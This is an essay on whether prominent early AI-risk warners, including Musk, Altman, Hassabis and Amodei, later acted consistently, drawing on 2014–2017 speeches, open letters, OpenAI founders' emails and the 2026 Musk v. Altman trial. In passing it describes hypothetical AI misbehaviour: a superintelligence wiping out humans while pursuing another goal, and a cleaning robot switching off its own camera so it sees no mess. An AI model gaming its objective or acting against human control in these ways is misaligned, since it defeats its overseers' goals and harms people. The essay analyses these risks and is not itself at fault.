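# Have Early AI Risk Warners Acted Consistently After Gaining Commercial or State Power?

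## The warnings of 2014 to 2017 and what acting consistently would mean

Between 2014 and 2017, several technologists and public figures warned general audiences that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm, possibly even human extinction. The best known of them were Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher, was less famous and worked more directly on the technical questions.

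A decade later, several of them can speed up or slow down the technology they warned about. Altman runs OpenAI, Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Amodei runs Anthropic. Musk founded the AI company xAI and spent part of 2025 working in the US government. All four companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time.

Most of the early warners never said that nobody should build AI, so a frightening quotation from 2015 followed by a product launch in 2025 is not enough to show hypocrisy, though critics often treat it that way. Judging the warners fairly requires their original wording, including the hedges, and some agreement about what counts as acting consistently with it.

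### What they said

The warnings mostly concerned AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name described at length how it might escape human control. Mainstream computer scientists had paid such risks little attention before 2015, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Famous people then brought the risks more attention. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* likened Musk to Tony Stark, the arms inventor who becomes Iron Man, and observed that the world listens when someone like that is worried.

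Musk gave his most quoted warning on October 24, 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, remarked on its unusual force. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, an audience member had asked whether Musk planned to enter the field himself and what he thought of it. Musk didn't say whether he had such plans. He guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", national and maybe international. He then compared AI research to the story of a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and said it doesn't work out.

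Musk had already invested in the AI company Vicarious. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisory board he had joined some months before, noted his explanation that he invested to keep an eye on the risks.

Altman set out his views in two blog posts in February and March 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that the machine would not need to be malicious. Developers give a program something to optimize, and programs often achieve it in ways nobody predicted. Because most goals could make use of resources that people now use, a capable enough program might wipe people out while pursuing something else, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman gave no date for this and thought it was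 probably somewhat far away, but he strongly criticized people who accepted the danger and then dismissed it as definitely remote.

Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, is the most specific of the early texts and lists things governments should do. Altman thought the United States would need a new agency because Washington had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would watch for groups training powerful systems, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do without having to explain their methods. Past a certain checkpoint, regulators could restrict development to computers without network access and require outside review of parts of the code and human intervention before each iteration of self-improving software. Groups that complied would get "lots of funding", especially safety researchers. Altman also wanted operating rules for the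 first superhuman system, though he conceded that nobody knew how to implement them. The system should not harm humanity, should detect rival systems but leave them alone, and should otherwise have no effect on the world.

Altman hedged a good deal. He offered the checkpoint safeguards as examples of what regulators could require, and doubted they would stop anything beyond accidental errors. He wanted regulation to slow innovation as little as possible, and he called the post the beginning of a conversation. In June 2015 he spoke more lightly, telling an interviewer that AI would most likely end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit maybe $100 billion to safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, noted that this was four orders of magnitude larger than the research grant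 program of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts, "especially Dario". The thanks show that Amodei engaged closely with the text, but not that he agreed with all of it. His own contributions from these years are drier. As a scientific adviser to GiveWell, he pointed to the risk that a country expecting a rival to hand military management and strategy to advanced AI might react in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. GiveWell reported his suggestion that this might be among the most serious and understudied dangers of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address.

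In June 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The paper also discusses how to supervise a system whose work is impractical to check in full, how to let it explore safely, and what happens when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. Amodei and his co-authors deliberately steered away from extreme scenarios, and the paper contains no apocalyptic warnings.

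Hawking, Gates and Legg spoke more briefly. Hawking's spring 2014 essay on AI had attracted attention before Musk spoke at MIT, and that December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015, Gates wrote that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. Legg had spoken earlier than any of them, naming AI in a 2011 interview as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

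Hassabis made his clearest early statement about remedies in January 2017, on a panel about superintelligence at a conference in Asilomar, California. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes a rough transcript. Hassabis suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols, or perhaps agree that their systems needed verifying and that this was "going to take 3 years". When asked for a core challenge, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety because it adds nothing to capability and may hold it back. Bostrom, on the same panel, thought the speed of progress would be very hard to change. He put more hope in the leading developer being far enough ahead to slow down for a few months.

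Musk gave the fullest account of his view on July 15, 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, found him unusually subdued. The transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, contains two arguments, the first about timing. Musk said governments normally regulate after bad things have happened and the public has complained for years. He considered that tolerable for cars, aircraft and drugs because their failures never threatened society as a whole, but said regulation of AI would come too late if governments waited.

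He also argued that a company whose rival builds AI has to build it too or the rival will "crush" it, and that shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. In his view, only a regulator can tell every team to pause at once until the regulator is convinced that going ahead is safe. Fortune (2017) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was among the critics of the speech.

At the same meeting Musk asked governors to lift the state franchise laws that kept Tesla from selling directly to buyers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). He told them he was against over-regulation, and Altman had written that technology is often over-regulated. Both men therefore presented AI as an exception to their usual politics, which makes their requests for AI regulation more credible. Musk's request is less credible in another respect, because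 he opposed laws that were already reducing Tesla's sales and supported AI regulation when no AI regulator existed to restrict him.

### What they signed

On January 11, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed all three DeepMind founders, Hawking and Musk among the first signatories. The letter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, and mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any. This is milder than the warning about extinction that people now often remember. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* pointed out at the time that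 the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research.

Signing the letter seems to have committed people to little. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent skeptic of extinction risk, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train AI. GiveWell said it was unsure how far the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control, which was one of many topics in an attached document. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what any individual believed, and the speeches and blog posts are much better.

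Two letters on autonomous weapons contained more definite requests. In July 2015 Musk, Hawking, Hassabis and many AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In August 2017 Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman joined more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies in urging the United Nations to protect people from such weapons. The second letter did not explicitly call for a ban.

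The Asilomar conference of January 2017 produced the broadest text, the Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Under the fifth, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The eighteenth calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The twenty-second requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth. Under the last, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than one state or organization. Amodei spoke at the conference on what could go wrong with AGI, Legg and Hassabis on superintelligence, and Altman on AI and law, according to the program in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). Musk, Hassabis and Hawking signed the principles, according to the Future of Life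 Institute (2018), which was celebrating the California legislature's endorsement of them.

Nobody at Asilomar proposed to stop developing AI. The preamble to the principles assumes its "continued development" and promises amazing opportunities from it. The organizers hoped the principles would supply "aspirational goals", as a Future of Life Institute newsletter (2017) put it, and attached no means of enforcement.

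Some academics distrusted the exercise for that reason. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that without transparency, the public must trust technology elites to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably, and that history gives many examples of such trust going wrong. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan thought the principles deserved scrutiny partly because so many signatories were wealthy and powerful.

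### Statements that later events can test

Much of this material is too vague to check. For example, a person can hold almost any position on AI and still want it to be "beneficial". The statements below are specific enough to compare with later conduct.

| Who and when | What they said | What keeping to it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | Governments should probably oversee AI, nationally and maybe internationally | He supports binding oversight when a concrete proposal is on the table |
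| Altman, March 2015 | A new agency should watch AI development, and companies should periodically show regulators their capabilities | He backs such an agency, and his company shows it new models on a regular schedule |
| Altman, March 2015 | Past a checkpoint, regulators should require safeguards, such as human approval of each step of self-improvement | His company names a checkpoint in advance and changes its practice on reaching it |
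| Altman, March and June 2015 | Governments should spend heavily on safety research | He goes on asking for the money |
| Musk, Hawking and Hassabis, July 2015 | Governments should ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | They support a ban and keep their companies out of such weapons |
| Amodei, August 2015 | AI in military strategy could unsettle nuclear deterrence | His company's military work comes with an account of how to avoid this |
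| Hassabis, January 2017 | Leading developers should agree on safety protocols, and perhaps on a long period of verification | He seeks such agreements and accepts delay for them |
| Musk and Hassabis, as Asilomar signatories, 2017 | Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners, and keep self-improving systems under strict control | Their companies share safety standards with rivals and hold to them under pressure |
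| Musk, July 2017 | A regulator should make every team pause until it is convinced that going ahead is safe | He supports giving a regulator that power over his own company |

Most of these warnings are requests to governments or to the whole field, and very few are promises about what the speaker alone would do. Someone who asks for a rule that binds everybody has not promised to follow it alone while rivals ignore it, and Musk told the governors that a company that tried to do so would lose. But it is fair to expect that person to keep wanting the rule, especially once it would bind them.

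### Belief, remedy and conduct

A person can be consistent in belief, remedy or conduct, and can be consistent in one without the others. They are consistent in belief if they still say the danger is about as grave as before, or give reasons for having changed their mind. They are consistent in remedy if they still support the measures they once proposed, and in conduct if they act in line with their earlier stated views, including any plan they had to build AI themselves. For example, a lab leader who stayed sincerely frightened for ten years but spent the last five lobbying against the agency he once asked for would be consistent in belief but not in remedy.

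Consistency of belief is the easiest kind to check. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg and Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then three of them ran frontier labs and had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Altman's 2015 phrase, "the greatest threat", was only slightly stronger.

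Fortune (2023) noted that Musk's name was missing. His absence is weak evidence about his beliefs, because two months earlier he had signed a more demanding letter that asked for a six-month pause. Hassabis has continued to give such warnings. In May 2026 he told a Stanford audience that the public is "right to be concerned" and that the coming decade leaves "little margin for error" (The Stanford Daily, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”*, 2026).

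The statement also shows the limits of the belief test. It contains no remedy, and Fortune remarked drily that it got rid of "that contentious pause business altogether". Signing it was close to cheap talk, the economists' term for a statement that people can make without giving anything up or committing themselves to anything.

Hassabis's proposed remedies can be compared across nine years. In 2017 he wanted leading developers to agree on safety protocols and perhaps on verification. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates Wall Street firms under government oversight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), frontier labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological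 and deceptive capabilities. Formal rules could follow once the testing had proved effective. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

Hassabis's remedy is recognizably the same kind as before: common procedures and outside checks before a system is released. But he spoke of three years in 2017 and of a month in 2026. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because in 2017 he was thinking aloud on a panel about systems more advanced than any that existed. He passes the test of remedy on direction, but whether the remedy is as strong remains an open question.

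On January 15, 2015, four days after the open letter appeared, Musk announced a gift of $10 million, through the Future of Life Institute, for research grants in line with the letter. He wanted to "support research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity", according to a statement quoted by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The sum was modest for a man with billions but enormous for the field. By GiveWell's figures, the two best-known organizations working on these risks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had annual budgets of about $1 million. Musk's conduct matched his words, since three months after calling AI the biggest existential threat, he paid for work on the problem with no obvious commercial return to expect. The gift was a costly signal, an act that reveals a belief because it would be too expensive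 for someone who did not hold it, but it was a weak one because a larger sacrifice would have revealed more.

### Building what one fears

The most common charge against these people is that they warned about AI and then built it. For several of them the charge fails, because their early statements supported building it. Altman wrote in 2015 that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman system, which implies that the good guys should be building. Hassabis and Legg had founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, before any of the famous warnings, as anyone who heard them at Asilomar would have known. When Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, they said they were doing it for humanity's benefit.

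Such plans rest on a race argument: someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better that a careful developer gets there first. Musk gave a broadly similar safety reason when he started xAI in 2023, saying that he wanted to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023). A person who believes the race argument acts consistently by building AI, even though the argument may be wrong and is certainly convenient for those who make it.

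The race argument, however, favors the careful developer only if it stays careful. If that developer skips the checkpoint, cuts the safety staff or opposes the regulator, its own reasoning leaves little reason to prefer it to the rival it meant to forestall. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the opposing view in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017). He held that cutting corners on safety is selfish, and that the only reason to race ahead at safety's expense is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. The race argument is an attempt to answer him by claiming that everyone benefits if a particular developer wins. Whether that answer is honest depends on what that developer does differently from the others.

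Musk's case is harder to judge than Altman's. At MIT, when someone asked whether he planned to enter the field, he compared AI development to a man summoning a demon, equipped with a pentagram and holy water and sure he can control it. Taken literally, this is an argument against even careful development. By 2017, however, Musk was saying that competition leaves companies no choice. He may have changed his mind by then, or he may never have meant the comparison so strictly. Because it was a metaphor in an unscripted answer, it is weak evidence of his position.

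Changing one's mind for good reasons is different from breaking a promise, and the early texts help to tell them apart because some writers stated their premises. Altman dismissed the worry that regulation would drive development out of the United States because he thought "a little bit of regulation" would not overcome American companies' huge head start. If he later opposed a rule because that head start had shrunk, he would be revising a premise he had stated in advance, and anyone could check whether the lead had shrunk and by how much. If he opposed the same rule without mentioning the old argument, or while the lead held, the charge of inconsistency would be much stronger. New evidence about the danger itself, in either direction, would also be a good reason to change position.

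Promises leave less room for a change of course. In a charter or a published safety rule, a company tells employees, donors and governments what it will do, and they act on it. Discovering later that the promise is hard to keep is not the same kind of reason for changing course, because the promise was meant to bind the company in that situation.

### Who gets remembered

Any judgment about early warners as a group faces a selection problem. The list of prominent signatories under the January 2015 letter has more than 80 names. Most were professors and researchers, and only a handful, among them Hassabis, Musk, Suleyman and Ilya Sutskever, went on to lead major AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who signed as researchers at a small non-profit, kept warning and never ran a lab. Altman, Amodei and Gates are not on that list, yet accounts of the early warnings include them because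 they later became prominent or already were.

The warners whom people remember are not a fair sample of those who warned. Somebody who concluded in 2015 that superintelligence was too dangerous to build would not have founded a company to build it, and so would not be in charge of one now. Every warner among today's lab leaders therefore decided to build, and this would be true even if power had never changed anybody's mind.

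Comparing each person with their own earlier self avoids part of the difficulty, since whether Altman still wants a new agency doesn't depend on how many other people once wanted one. But a subtler bias remains, because the quotations that survive from 2014 to 2017 are the most alarming ones, which people thought worth repeating. An ordinary later statement will nearly always look like a retreat by comparison. Altman's line about the end of the world has been repeated much more often than his remark, that same spring, that regulation should cause as little drag on innovation as possible. A reader who knew only the first would be surprised by views he had already expressed in the second.

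## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other and said in court

People who warn the public about a danger may also want to impress their audience or recruit from it. What they write to colleagues is usually a better guide to what they believe, and much of what Musk and Altman wrote to theirs is now public. The two men co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In 2024 Musk, who by then had a competing company, xAI, sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning its non-profit purpose. Years of emails, text messages and notes became public through the dispute.

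Each side released the messages that helped its case. Oliver Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the messages in order and marks those that OpenAI published itself, some of them partly redacted. Most of the others come from court filings. OpenAI's timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) begins in November 2015, when Musk questioned the non-profit structure. Habryka's archive begins six months earlier, with an email from Altman that reveals more about him and Musk.

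### A rival to Google

In February 2015, Altman publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. On May 25, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world, and added that they would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

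Altman made this race argument privately before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it later to excuse a business. On his blog he had written about good guys and bad guys in general, but here the developer to beat was Google, DeepMind's owner. He gave Musk no reason for thinking Google would be worse.

In June Altman gave Musk more detail about the plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern the technology and decide what was good for the world when that was unclear. Altman also wanted to hold a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it, and then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk answered "Agree on all". Altman's reason for waiting was an ordinary tactical one, but it meant that he was willing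 to let regulation, which he had publicly called for, wait for his own project.

By November the plan included a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. It resembles the checkpoints Altman had wanted regulators to impose, except that the lab's own board would do the checking and the rule covered releasing a dangerous system but not building one.

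Musk did not comment on the rule in his reply. He disliked the structure because he thought paying researchers a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. He thought it "Probably better to have a standard C corp", meaning an ordinary American company, "with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI has emphasized this line, which shows that Musk was open to a for-profit before OpenAI began. But less than three weeks later, he drafted the opening of the launch announcement, which described a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

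Musk also thought the $100 million the founders planned to announce would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's budgets. He told them to announce $1 billion instead and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He put in $38 million in the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open among themselves before they raised it in public. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI technology away, which he and Altman had been praising in interviews, might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open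 as it got closer to AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, offered a similar caveat to a fact checker at Wired, but he did not mention recruitment.

From then on, Musk repeatedly expressed fear of DeepMind in his emails. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, when The New York Times asked for his reaction to Zuckerberg's criticism of AI fears, he told an aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was "why we created OpenAI".

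### The negotiations of 2017

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed far more computing power. Researchers used to gain little from a large cluster of chips, because they could only use it to run many small experiments side by side. Now they could link hundreds of chips to run a single experiment about 100 times bigger, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, an enormous sum for a charity.

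Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed if it was "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, about eight times as many chips, more staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He did not list safety research. He may have taken it for granted, since he was writing to the man paying for the chips, but the list fairly represents what the founders' business emails were about.

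On July 13 Musk told Brockman that the non-profit structure had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman, who reported this by text that evening, said he and Sutskever agreed. Two days later Musk told the US governors that rivals would crush any company that held back, which was close to the problem he then faced. On July 21 he forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a non-profit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit, and at an unknown date a government project.

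The founders then negotiated over who would own and run the new company. OpenAI says Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the chief executive job. The evidence is good for some of these demands and weaker for others.

The evidence on how much equity Musk wanted is a September 4 text message that described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60 percent. OpenAI attributed it to Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with the lab, but Habryka's archive attributes it to Brockman. The attribution matters because Zilis was Musk's ally, while Brockman was bargaining against him. In the archive's version, the message answers a question Zilis had just asked, so Brockman is more likely to have written it.

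In an email of September 13, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the influence. If everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". Musk was demanding initial control and promising to dilute it, which is milder than "absolute control" if one believes the promise.

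On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that although he denied wanting this, the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and said it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk do the same.

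Their letter also criticized Altman. They credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it, but said they could not fully trust his judgment. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions.

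OpenAI published this letter as evidence against Musk, although much of it is about Altman and about its writers' own greed. That makes it one of the more trustworthy documents in the case.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

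### The journal, Tesla and Musk's exit

On September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the non-profit. But in his private journal for November 6, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

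Musk's lawyers put these lines in a court filing, and OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It argued that Musk had demanded a binding commitment to the non-profit, with extra board seats for himself, and that Brockman was explaining why it would be wrong to accept those terms and break them later. According to OpenAI, nobody accepted the terms, so nobody lied. This account fits the remark about a lie quite well, but it fits less well with Brockman's prediction that, if it came to a fight, Musk would "correctly" accuse his co-founders of hiding their wish for a for-profit that left him out.

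Musk's side had also trimmed its quotations. Its filing cited notes of a September 2017 call to say that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor. The fuller notes show him asking how to move from a non-profit to something essentially philanthropic that "is B-corp or C-corp or something". He said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Shortly afterwards, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Musk later argued that a for-profit OpenAI betrayed what he had paid for. That is hard to reconcile with these actions unless he objects to how large and profitable the for-profit became.

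Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The same day, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, advised him that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale and might be making things worse by publishing its research without being able to compete. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as "its cash cow", so that Tesla's sales of self-driving cars would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right".

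The two had already objected to relying on Tesla in their September letter, because it owed its shareholders the highest return it could get, which was not OpenAI's mission. Tesla made sense if Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, which was the reason he gave, but a car company with public shareholders was an odd choice if his concern was that nobody should develop AGI for private profit.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. OpenAI says he told the staff to pursue billions of dollars a year by whatever path they saw, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. According to OpenAI's first published account of the split, he had also withheld funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries. PC Gamer, whose writer read the case documents, also reported that Musk's donations slowed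 sharply in 2017.

OpenAI kept telling Musk its plans. In March 2018 Zilis wrote to him that Altman was considering letting companies invest for a return of up to 50 times their money. That December Musk told the founders they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the new for-profit arm, and after the news came out Musk asked him only to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In October 2022 Musk learned that OpenAI was worth $20 billion and texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch". Altman replied that "this feels bad", offered him equity, as OpenAI had done before, and said he had none himself.

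### The trial

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, refused to dismiss Musk's main claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she thought the evidence was unclear and sent the claim to a jury. The trial began in late April and lasted three weeks.

Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a mainly commercial business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate investor, of helping them. He wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, AP reported, and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Any damages would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm rather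 than to Musk, but his company xAI would have gained a great deal if a court had dismantled its competitor.

The defendants answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever. They said Musk knew this and was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

The trial produced little testimony about whether AI is dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside its scope when Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and witness for Musk, could discuss. Safety came up mostly as a question of who would control AI. Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The 2017 letter supports him on this, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it, and they were uneasy about Altman's own wish to be in charge.

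The testimony about money hurt OpenAI. AP reported that Brockman testified his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. In 2017 he had criticized himself for thinking too much about financial returns.

More of the trial was about candor. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, spoke about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, which he reversed within days. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quoted Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, telling jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". OpenAI's lawyer called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That was an exaggeration, since Brockman's journal corroborates Musk on at least one point, that his co-founders wanted a for-profit without him. After two weeks of testimony, Max Chafkin wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Musk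 v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) that both sides appeared to be surrendering the "moral high ground", which Musk had in 2017 called "absolutely vital" to keep.

On May 18, the nine jurors found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

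No court has decided whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduced part of the verdict form, on which the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The article also suggested that the jurors were persuaded by the argument that Musk himself once proposed a for-profit, but nothing on the form supports that. People who cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI stayed true to its founding purpose are mistaken, and so was Musk when he wrote that there was "no question" that the defendants had stolen a charity.

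Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, which appeals courts rarely reopen. As of late October 2026, there was no sign of a decision on the appeal.

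Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, a separate part of the lawsuit, are unresolved. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. The judge has been skeptical of the claims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made them no easier to prove, because so many witnesses had described fierce competition among AI companies.

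### What they were afraid of

The founders' private messages do show worry about safety. Besides his warning about openness, Sutskever said on the September 2017 call that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk" (existential risk) by building friendly AGI. In January 2018 OpenAI's safety staff voiced concerns about a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens, and Altman wanted to hear the whole team before going ahead. That month Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". It would be hard to argue from these messages that the founders made up the danger for publicity.

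Brockman's email was more strategic than those lines suggest, though. They come from a list of ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called "Our biggest tool". The first was to try to remain a non-profit, although less than three months earlier he had written in his journal that he wanted something else. He seems to have believed in the danger and also seen how that belief could help OpenAI.

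Musk's emails, by contrast, hardly mention AI that nobody can control, though at MIT in 2014 he had compared AI to a demon that its summoner wrongly thinks he can control. In the emails he writes mostly about who will control AI, whether that is DeepMind, Google or China. This matters for judging his conduct, because owning the lab doesn't make AI controllable, but someone who fears a rival's AGI can remove that fear by building it first. His wish for control in 2017 was consistent with fear of a rival's AGI and with the race argument, but it conflicted with his April 2016 statement that no one person should control AI.

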